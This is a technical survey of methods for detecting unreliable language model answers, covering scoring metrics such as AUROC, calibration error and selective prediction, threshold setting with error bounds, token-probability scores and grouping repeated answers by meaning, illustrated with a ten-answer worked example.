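# Uncertainty Estimation and Prompting Baselines for Detecting Unreliable Language Model Answers

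## What is an unreliable answer, and how is a detector scored?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots use these models to answer questions, and their answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. A reader can't tell from the wording of "the war ended in 1648" whether it is a fact or a guess. Researchers have therefore built methods that flag individual answers as possibly unreliable without looking up the truth. Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that use only the model's text in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Other methods also use numbers from inside the model.

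A *detector* takes a question and a model's answer and returns a score or a flag, without access to the correct answer. Most detectors return a *confidence score*, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, but some return an *uncertainty score*, which is higher when the answer is less likely to be correct. The user picks a threshold, and the system flags every answer whose confidence falls below it. The system can then withhold the flagged answer, pass the question to a person, or route it to a stronger model. Researchers compare a new detector with a *baseline*, which is a simple, established method.

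Whether a detector can find an error depends partly on whether the model makes that error consistently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training data may instead repeat the same wrong answer every time, and a method that looks for inconsistency will miss it. Most tests ignore this distinction and label each answer correct or wrong, though how graders arrive at those labels is disputed.

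### How a model writes an answer

Language models process and generate text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the answer so far. The program picks one token, appends it, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) treat this product as the text-generation counterpart of the oldest confidence score for classifiers, the probability of the predicted class.

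The program can always pick the most likely token, or it can *sample*, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one.

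Many detectors ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers, so they depend on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero every repetition is the same, and Lin and colleagues warn that their methods, which all measure variation between answers, then give degenerate results. Wang and Zhang drew five answers per question at temperature 1.0 for the methods that need repetition, and used 0.1 where a single answer was enough. It is therefore normal for the answer being assessed and the answers used to assess it to be generated at different temperatures.

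### White-box and black-box access

*White-box* methods need the model's token probabilities or its internal states, the arrays of numbers it computes while producing each token. *Black-box* methods need only the text it generates. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it has white-box access. With a commercial model, the provider decides what access users get, and this can differ between models. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, support for request parameters varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer).

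Users of some commercial models apparently can neither read the token probabilities nor choose the temperature. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support "logprobs", the logarithms of the token probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. A user in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, tabulated which settings each model accepts and noted that reasoning models generally do not allow sampling parameters such as temperature. Forum posts like these are decent evidence of what developers encountered at the time, but weak evidence of policy.

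The boundary is not completely sharp, because someone without access to a probability can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers. Lin and colleagues point this out for P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and add that the repetition is expensive.

### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

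An uncertainty score $U(x)$ is a single number for the question $x$, while a confidence score $C(x,y)$ also depends on the answer $y$. Lin and colleagues use the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. They chose this question because the game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. Suppose a model, asked ten times, answers 2018 seven times and 2017 three times. The spread of those answers is an uncertainty score for the question, and the confidence score might be 0.7 for 2018 and 0.3 for 2017.

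A question-level score cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question. It also mixes the model's ignorance with ambiguity in the question. In the Eagles example, the answers can vary widely without any of them being wrong. In 2023 experiments on models such as LLaMA and GPT-3.5, Lin and colleagues found that answer-specific scores generally predicted the correctness of individual answers better. Researchers still use both kinds. Wang and Zhang convert every uncertainty score into a confidence score, preserving the order of the questions, so that they can compare all methods on one scale. This conversion is sensible, but it cannot add answer-specific information to a question-level score.

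### Ten answers: precision, recall and the base rate

One small example can illustrate most of the measures in this field. A model has answered ten questions, six correctly and four incorrectly, and a detector has given each answer a confidence score. For each row, the last column gives the share of correct answers in that row and all rows above it.

| Rank | Confidence score | Answer | Share correct so far |
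|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | wrong | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.85 | correct | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | correct | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.60 | correct | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | correct | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.52, the system flags the three answers scored 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, two of which are wrong. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 2/3. *Recall* is the share of all wrong answers that the system flags, here 2 of 4, or 1/2. The system misses the wrong answer scored 0.88, which is higher than the scores of four correct answers.

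Whether a precision of 2/3 is good depends on the *base rate*, the share of all answers in the test that are wrong, which is 0.40 here. If someone flags $k$ answers at random, $0.4k$ of them will be wrong on average, so the expected precision is $0.4k/k = 0.40$, equal to the base rate for any $k$. The detector's precision of 0.67 is therefore an improvement over the 0.40 expected from random flagging.

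*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$. For the threshold at 0.52, F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. Flagging all ten answers without using the detector gives a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1, so F1 is also 4/7. An F1 score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from flagging every answer on the same test.

Precision also depends on the base rate of wrong answers, so a figure measured on one model may not apply to another. The detector in the example flags half of the wrong answers and one in six of the correct ones. If those rates stay the same for a better model that errs on only 10% of questions, then among 1,000 answers the detector flags 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 150 of the 900 correct ones, for a precision of 1/4. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the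 same point for biology with 20 cases. Their classifier had a precision of 0.60 when half of the cases were positive and 0.33 when a quarter were, but its accuracy was 0.60 both times.

The effect is large in practice. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the small model Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, reached about 95% on CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage. Flagging at random would have a precision of about 0.75 in the first setting and about 0.05 in the second, so a table of precisions is very hard to interpret without the base rates.

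### Ranking without a threshold

All the figures so far depend on a single threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.88 has two correct answers above it, the one at 0.55 has five, and those at 0.40 and 0.30 each have all six. So 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

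AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones, so its expected value does not depend on how many there are of each, and random scoring gives 0.5 at any base rate. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors across tests. But it can hide a drop in precision, since the detector whose precision fell from 2/3 to 1/4 could have had the same AUROC both times. AUROC also weighs every pair equally, including pairs with scores far below any threshold a cautious user would consider.

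### Calibration

Ranking concerns only the order of the scores, while *calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) treats ranking and calibration as separate evaluation tasks, and halving all ten scores in the example shows why. The order stays the same, so AUROC is still 19/24, but the top answer now has a confidence of 0.475, which should not be read as its probability of being correct.

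The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Splitting the ten answers into two bins of five gives an upper bin with an average confidence of 0.876 and an accuracy of 0.80, and a lower bin with 0.47 and 0.40. The gaps are 0.076 and 0.07, so ECE is 0.073. With ten bins of equal width, the number Wang and Zhang use, the same answers give an ECE of about 0.18, because several bins hold a single answer and their accuracy can only be 0 or 1. On small tests, ECE therefore depends a good deal on the choice of bins.

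A more serious weakness of ECE is that a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for finding errors. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) note in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* that a model with 50% accuracy can achieve perfect ECE by assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every answer.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The ten answers score 0.181, and the wrong answer at 0.88 contributes over two fifths of the total because squaring gives the most weight to confident errors. A constant confidence of 0.60 for every answer would score 0.24, and the halved scores do worse, at 0.265. The Brier score therefore depends on both ranking and calibration. It is a fair summary of the two, but a bad value does not show whether ranking or calibration is at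 fault.

In practice, a method can have a good ECE and a weak AUROC on one dataset, and the reverse on another. When Wang and Zhang had GPT-5-mini reason step by step and then state its confidence, it had an excellent ECE of about 0.01 on CoQA but an AUROC of only 0.68. On HotpotQA, its ECE was far worse, at 0.12, and its AUROC far better, at 0.83. The difference is probably due to the base rate, since a model that is right 96% of the time on CoQA can be well calibrated by reporting high confidence on every answer, without separating out the few that are wrong.

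A patient who reads "80% sure" needs that figure to be calibrated, but flagging the weakest answers only requires ranking them correctly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) observes that strictly increasing transformations of the scores do not change accuracy on the retained answers. A user with some labelled answers can also repair calibration afterwards by learning what accuracy each score corresponds to, but there is no similarly easy way to repair a poor ranking.

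### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and defers the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a selective classifier as two functions, one that makes a prediction and one that decides whether to accept it. *Coverage* is the share of cases the classifier accepts. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate when answers are scored as right or wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too.

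The *accuracy-coverage curve* plots this trade-off. In the example, accuracy is 1.00 when the system accepts only the top two answers, 0.83 at the top six, and 0.60 when it accepts everything (last column of the table). Averaging the ten values gives an area under the curve of about 0.78. Random scores would give 0.60, the model's overall accuracy. A perfect ranking would give 0.89, since even an ideal detector must accept some wrong answers at full coverage. Papers report this area under several names (AUARC, AURAC, selective classification AUC), and some plot risk instead of accuracy, in which case lower is better. The area depends on the model's accuracy, so it should be used to compare detectors only on the same set of answers. The *prediction rejection ratio* adjusts for this by dividing the detector's improvement over random scores by that of a perfect ranking. In the example it is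 (0.78 − 0.60)/(0.89 − 0.60), or about 0.62.

In 2023, Lin and colleagues raised LLaMA's accuracy on the trivia questions of TriviaQA from 62% to around 90% by keeping only the more confident half of its answers. LLaMA had answered more than a third of the questions wrong, so there were many errors to remove.

The curve is less informative when many answers have the same score. Shrivastava and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave a confidence of 0.9 to half of the examples across 12 datasets, so no threshold can separate the answers in that half. To compute the area under the curve, they add a little random noise to each score, which in effect ranks the tied answers at random.

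An area averages over every level of coverage, but a user with a strict limit on errors cares about one end of the curve. *Coverage at a chosen risk*, written C@r, is the largest share of answers that the system can accept while keeping their error rate at or below $r$. In the example, C@5, the coverage at 5% risk, is 0.2 because the third answer is wrong, and accepting it would raise the error rate to one in three. At 20% risk, coverage is 0.6. One confident mistake near the top of the ranking can greatly reduce coverage at strict limits while barely changing AUROC.

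Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, found the same thing at scale. They compared two ways of training a model to state its confidence on mathematics problems. Both trained models answered 73.1% of the problems correctly. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 19.3 for the first and 12.5 for the second, a clear but moderate gap. The gap in C@5 was much larger. At a 5% error limit, the first model could answer only 0.8% of the problems, while the second could answer 42.4%. These C@5 figures are best cases, because the threshold for C@r is chosen using the correctness labels of the same answers it is scored on, whereas a deployed system has to fix its threshold beforehand.

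### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, one runs the model and the detector on a *calibration set* of questions with known answers and finds the cut-off that would have met the target. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of target, maximizing coverage at a fixed risk and minimizing risk at a fixed coverage.

Fixing the coverage is easy because it requires only the distribution of scores, not labels. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split test sets in half, set the threshold on one half for a target share of abstentions, and checked it on the other. The actual share missed the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average in every setting. A user can therefore reliably send the weakest 20% of answers to a human reviewer. Estimating how many of the other 80% are wrong does require labels, and the accuracy of that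 estimate depends on how many are available.

The ten answers make a very bad calibration set because a single answer can change the results sharply. Keeping risk at or below 5% requires a threshold of 0.90, which gives 20% coverage. Without the one wrong answer at 0.88, the threshold drops to 0.60 and coverage rises to 5 of 9, or 56%. Precision is just as unstable. Lowering the cut-off for flags from 0.52 to 0.45 removes one correct answer from the flagged group and raises precision from 2/3 to 1, but ten answers are too few to show that this second detector makes no false alarms in general.

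Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a more careful procedure. For each candidate threshold they count the accepted answers, $n$, and the errors among them. They then compute an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error rate exceeds only with some small probability $\delta$. Finally they choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target, and if there is none, they report that the target is unattainable. The simpler of their two bounds, after Hoeffding, adds a margin to the observed error rate:

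$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The other, after Clopper and Pearson, computes the exact limit from the binomial distribution and is tighter when errors are rare.

Both bounds are loose when there are few examples. The two answers at the top of the table contain no errors, but with $\delta$ at 5% the exact upper bound on their true error rate is 78%. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 error-free accepted answers under the exact bound and 600 under Hoeffding's. These numbers hold for one threshold chosen in advance. Trying $K$ thresholds requires dividing $\delta$ by $K$, so with ten candidates the exact bound requires 104 error-free answers instead of 59.

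Dong and Shinnou ran the procedure on seven open models from 2023 and 2024, over 100 random splits of the data. They used semantic entropy as the score, which measures how widely repeated answers spread across groups that share a meaning. For Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the Hoeffding bound gave no threshold for a 5% error target in any of the 100 splits, and the exact bound gave none in 34. At a 10% target, both bounds gave a threshold in every split, and the system could accept 50% of the questions with the Hoeffding bound and 62% with the exact bound. For Vicuna-13B, the exact bound certified a 5% threshold in only 14 splits, and in those the accepted answers were wrong 5.5% of the time on average, which is above the target. This is consistent with the theorem, because its guarantee treats "no threshold" as a success and is therefore weaker for the runs that do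 return one. The experiments also scanned all the observed scores without dividing $\delta$, while the proof assumes a fixed list of candidates and a corrected $\delta$.

Choosing the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable is risky more generally because risk does not rise smoothly as coverage grows. In the table, at a 25% limit, the top six answers pass with one error, the top seven fail with two, and the top eight pass again with two. A search for the largest passing set can therefore skip past a failing one because the next answer happens to be correct. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which an earlier method of this type misses its target even though calibration and test data come from the same source. The paper's method starts from a strict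 threshold certified as safe on separate data and relaxes it by a limited number of ranks. This method is conservative, and it gains little or abstains altogether when the safe threshold has little margin.

More labels help if they come from questions like those the detector will be used on. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used 500 labelled answers to set thresholds meant to flag a chosen share of the errors. They then measured how far the actual recall on 1,000 new answers was from that target, and averaged the gap over all targets from 0 to 1. When both sets of questions came from TriviaQA, 17 of 19 detectors had an average gap below 0.05 with Llama-3-8B (2024), while the gaps with GPT-4o-mini (2024) ran from about 0.05 to 0.12. The researchers then set the thresholds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,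 and tested them on TriviaQA again. A few detectors, including semantic entropy, stayed within 0.10 for both models. For P(True) on Llama-3-8B, the gap grew from 0.035 to 0.255, which means that recall on the trivia questions missed its target by about 25 percentage points on average.

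## What do the probabilities of the generated words reveal?

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, and the detectors that need the least computation reuse these probabilities. They need white-box access, but no repeated answers or second model. Malinin and Gales (2020) worked out the formulas before today's chatbots existed, in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, for machine translation and speech recognition, where programs also generate text one token at a time.

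### Scores from a single answer

For an answer of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a question $x$, the *sequence log-probability* is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. The sum is never positive, and values nearer zero mean more confidence. Each extra token adds another negative term, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones whatever they contain. The *length-normalized log-probability* corrects for this by dividing the sum by $L$. *Perplexity* turns the same average into an uncertainty score:

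$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

If every chosen token had a probability of one half, perplexity would be 2. Perplexity and the length-normalized log-probability always rank answers identically, so they have the same AUROC. Normalized and unnormalized scores, on the other hand, can disagree:

| Answer | Joint probability | Log-probability | Average per token | Perplexity |
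|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens at 0.90 each | 0.66 | −0.42 | −0.105 | 1.11 |
| 20 tokens at 0.95 each | 0.36 | −1.03 | −0.051 | 1.05 |

The short answer is more probable as a whole, but the long one has the higher average per token. Neither score works in every case, because the joint probability penalizes length and the average can hide one doubtful word. Suppose a twenty-token answer contains a date token with probability 0.30 and nineteen other tokens with probability 0.99 each. Its perplexity is 1.07, better than that of the four-token answer in the table, even though the date is close to a guess.

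*Mean token entropy* uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each position:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_l, \qquad H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It does not depend on which token the program picked. If two candidates have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 either way, but the negative log-probability is 0.11 if the program picked the likely token and 2.30 if it picked the unlikely one.

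When Malinin and Gales scored translations with ensembles of ten models, log-probability detected errors better than token entropy. Its prediction rejection ratio was 45.8% on English–German and 39.0% on English–French, compared with 28.1% and 25.9% for token entropy. Malinin and Gales's explanation is that entropy reflects the chance of an error at a given position, while the probability of the chosen token reflects the chance that this particular token is wrong. The gap was smaller in speech recognition, which leaves less choice of wording (65.9% against 61.2% on clean recordings).

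The same experiments show that a model can assign high probability to a failed translation. When given French or German sentences, models that translate from English into German often copied the input straight to the output with high probability. Log-probability detected the French input with an AUROC of about 0.19, far worse than guessing.

### One fact, many wordings

All of these scores are computed for a particular string of tokens, but the reader cares about the fact it expresses. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these strings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. The model names Paris 95% of the time, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the answer "It's Paris" because that string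 has a probability of only 0.30. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, and the probability of a single answer is only part of that sum. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the problem, because the whole answer is one letter.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) found that these scores get worse as answers get longer, which one would expect because longer answers can be worded in more ways. They tested two older open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on question answering, translation and summarization. Sequence probability and perplexity both had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.71 (where 1 is perfect) for outputs of one or two characters, but only 0.26 for outputs of more than 210 characters. Mean token entropy fell from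 0.68 to 0.17.

Dividing by length therefore does not solve the problem. Long and short outputs come from different tasks, which could explain part of the decline. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because one method that compares the meanings of repeated answers scored 0.64 on the shortest outputs and 0.63 on the longest.

### Weighting words and pooling answers

One remedy is to give more weight to the words that carry the meaning. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), Duan, Cheng and colleagues use the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. Only "density" really matters, but a low probability for "of" can dominate the score. Their method, SAR, deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes, using a separate model that rates the similarity of two sentences. The *relevance* of a token is one minus that similarity.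 SAR then rescales the relevances to sum to one and uses them as weights $\tilde{R}_l$:

$$\text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \tilde{R}_l \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Suppose "of" has a probability of 0.3 and the other three words have a probability of 0.9 each. The plain average of the negative log-probabilities is 0.38. If "of" has a weight of 0.05, the weighted average is 0.16.

Weighting is a sensible idea, but by itself it gains little. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models from 2023, including LLaMA-2-chat, on TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ, with five sampled answers per question. The average AUROC was 0.644 for length-normalized log-probability, 0.678 for TokenSAR and 0.675 for the plain sum of log-probabilities. TokenSAR therefore made up for the loss from normalization but barely improved on the plain sum. In tests by Vashurin and colleagues, TokenSAR scored within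 0.01 of perplexity at every output length.

SAR gains more from its other component, which compares whole answers. It increases each sampled answer's probability by a share of the other answers' probabilities, in proportion to their similarity. This reduces the penalty for unusual wordings of a common answer. This component alone raised the average AUROC to 0.727, and combining it with token weighting gave 0.724.

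Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, also pool several answers but ignore their meaning. Their method, PRO, estimates the entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers from the $K$ most probable ones it generated, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$:

$$\text{PRO} = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

This is a lower bound on the entropy. Every answer outside the top $K$ has a probability $p$ of at most $p_K$, so its entropy term $-p \log p$ is at least $-p \log p_K$. Summing these bounds and adding the exact terms for the top $K$ gives the formula. With $K = 1$, PRO reduces to the negative log-probability of the best answer. If the two best answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, PRO is 0.69 for $K = 1$ and 0.95 for $K = 2$.

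PRO drops answers whose probability is below a threshold $\alpha$, so the number it keeps, $K$, varies by question. On three question-answering datasets and five open models from 2023 and 2024, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, against 0.715 for the log-probability of the best answer. It was the best or joint best of eight methods in 11 of 15 settings.

However, the gain is very uneven across models and datasets. About two thirds of the improvement over the single-answer score comes from Llama2-13B on two of the datasets. In five settings, the tuned $\alpha$ was above 0.5, so at most one answer could pass this threshold, and PRO's AUROC was within 0.002 of the single-answer score.

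PRO also requires more compute and labelled data than its title suggests. It uses no model of meaning, but it needs ten generations per question from beam search, which keeps several high-probability continuations at once. Tuning $\alpha$ takes about 100 labelled examples for each pair of model and dataset, though Nguyen and colleagues suggest $\alpha = 0.4$ when no labels are available.

### Finding the wrong words in a long answer

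A single score for a whole biography doesn't show which date in it is wrong. Token probabilities might, because each one belongs to a specific place in the text. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these probabilities can locate errors. The study split 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units such as "March 9, 1941", which it calls entities. GPT-4o mapped existing fact-level labels onto the entities, and the mapping was checked by hand. These labels marked 15% of the entities as wrong. The study then used 17 open models, from families such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, to compute token probabilities for the finished text.

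The results for Llama3-8B, at the threshold with the best F1 for each method, were:

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR (token weights) | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Flagging every entity would give a precision of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26, and log-probability and entropy do barely better than that. *Claim-conditioned probability* takes the most likely alternatives to each token and counts only those that keep or contradict the meaning, but its best threshold here flagged every entity. *Focus* did best. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that depend on them.

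Word position explains part of the failure. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. But uncertainty, as measured by log-probability, tended to be high at the start of a sentence, where many openings are possible, and low towards the end. Names also tend to have low probabilities even when they are correct. Using a larger model from the same family usually changed the results by less than 0.01.

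A serious objection to this design is that ChatGPT wrote the biographies, so the probabilities measure how predictable its text is to another model, not how confident ChatGPT was. Vashurin and colleagues argue that the same set-up biased the results of an earlier study. In their own test, each model wrote its own biographies and GPT-4 checked the individual claims. For Mistral 7B in English, the joint probability of a claim's tokens had an AUROC of 0.65, which is still weak, and claim-conditioned probability had 0.74. Claims are larger units than entities, so the two tests are not directly comparable, but the near-random result for plain probabilities is probably too pessimistic for a model that scores its own text.

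### What later training changes

The link between probability and correctness comes largely from *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the models above are old, and current models go through much more training after that stage.

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that follows. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this should produce calibrated answers. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for a group of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from it would lower the training loss, and a well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is available. They assume, plausibly but without proof, that pretraining finds these improvements.

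More than 650 evaluations tested the prediction on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Each evaluation drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. Nearly all *base models*, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even below one billion parameters. Many models trained further to follow instructions were not well calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

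In the cleanest comparison, of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. Both kinds of training reward accurate probabilities. Calibration was significantly worse in the third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair. These experiments measure calibration over meanings, not how well probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones, so they do not show that the log-probability of a single answer is any worse at finding errors after this training.

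Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, now standard for reasoning models, provides even less incentive for a model's probabilities to match its chances of being correct. Suppose that, given the information a model has, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If training instead awards one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, choosing A with probability $q$ earns $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$ points on average, which is highest at $q = 1$. The ideal policy therefore always answers A, and its probability no longer shows the 40% risk of error. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such a reward also encourages guessing.

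Rodriguez and Rohrbach cite Nakkiran and colleagues as showing that training on checkable answers weakens the link between likelihood and correctness. Nakkiran and colleagues do report that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks calibration, and their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on checkable answers. However, their three-way Mistral comparison tested preference optimization, not training on checkable answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They report that training on checkable answers makes models excessively confident in wrong answers, and they trace this to a conflict between the updates that raise accuracy and those that reduce calibration error. Separating the two objectives improved calibration while keeping accuracy in mathematics and coding on a par with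 standard training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that calibration has to be trained for.

Token probabilities can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If it wrongly writes "17 × 6 = 112" and then gives 112 as its final answer, the final tokens can have a probability near 1 because they follow from the earlier mistake. As Rodriguez and Rohrbach put it, the likelihood of the final answer then reflects consistency with one sampled line of reasoning. Scoring the whole text instead includes hundreds of tokens that have little to do with the answer.

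Across repeated runs, the effect can be the opposite. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step on mathematics problems, the models became underconfident, although the same models were calibrated when they answered at once. They attribute this to a model's inability to predict its final answer before it has done the working. They also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers to school mathematics problems from the question alone, and calibration was better where this prediction was easy. With written reasoning, the most common of the 50 answers to a school mathematics problem was almost always correct, but it often had only a weak plurality.

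## What does disagreement among repeated answers reveal?

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. It does not require token probabilities, which many users cannot access, and it can group answers that share a meaning, whereas the probability of one string covers only one wording. The method assumes that a model will consistently give a fact it has learned, though perhaps in different words, and that its guesses will vary. This is often true, but models can also repeat the same mistake or give different answers that are all correct.

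### Grouping answers by meaning

Before it can count agreements, the program has to recognize that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, did this with an *entailment model*, a fairly small language model that reads two texts and classifies the pair as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction or neutral. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other. One direction is not enough, because "She was born in May 1852" implies "She was born in 1852" but not the reverse. The procedure has three steps:

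1. Sample $M$ answers to the question at a temperature above zero.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. If the two imply each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Compute a score from the sizes or the probabilities of the groups.

The entailment model reads the question before each answer because "Paris" on its own is not a statement that can entail another. Comparing an answer with only one member of each group requires fewer comparisons, but it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Lin and colleagues point out that an entailment model's outputs may not satisfy this assumption. Kuhn and colleagues checked the method against 300 hand-labelled answers and found that the entailment model's accuracy was 92.7% on TriviaQA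 and 95.5% on CoQA.

How finely to divide meanings is partly a matter of judgement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1 October 1998" and another was "1998". The strict two-way test put these in separate groups, so the correct answer looked uncertain. For short answers about people's lives, the researchers used a looser test, in which at least one answer must imply the other and the two must not contradict each other.

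### Scoring the spread

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The simplest score is *answer agreement*, or *self-consistency*, the share of samples that match the answer being assessed. Canberra would score 0.6 and Sydney 0.3. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) computes this score for the greedy answer, which is generated by always picking the most likely token, and counts matches either by string or by meaning.

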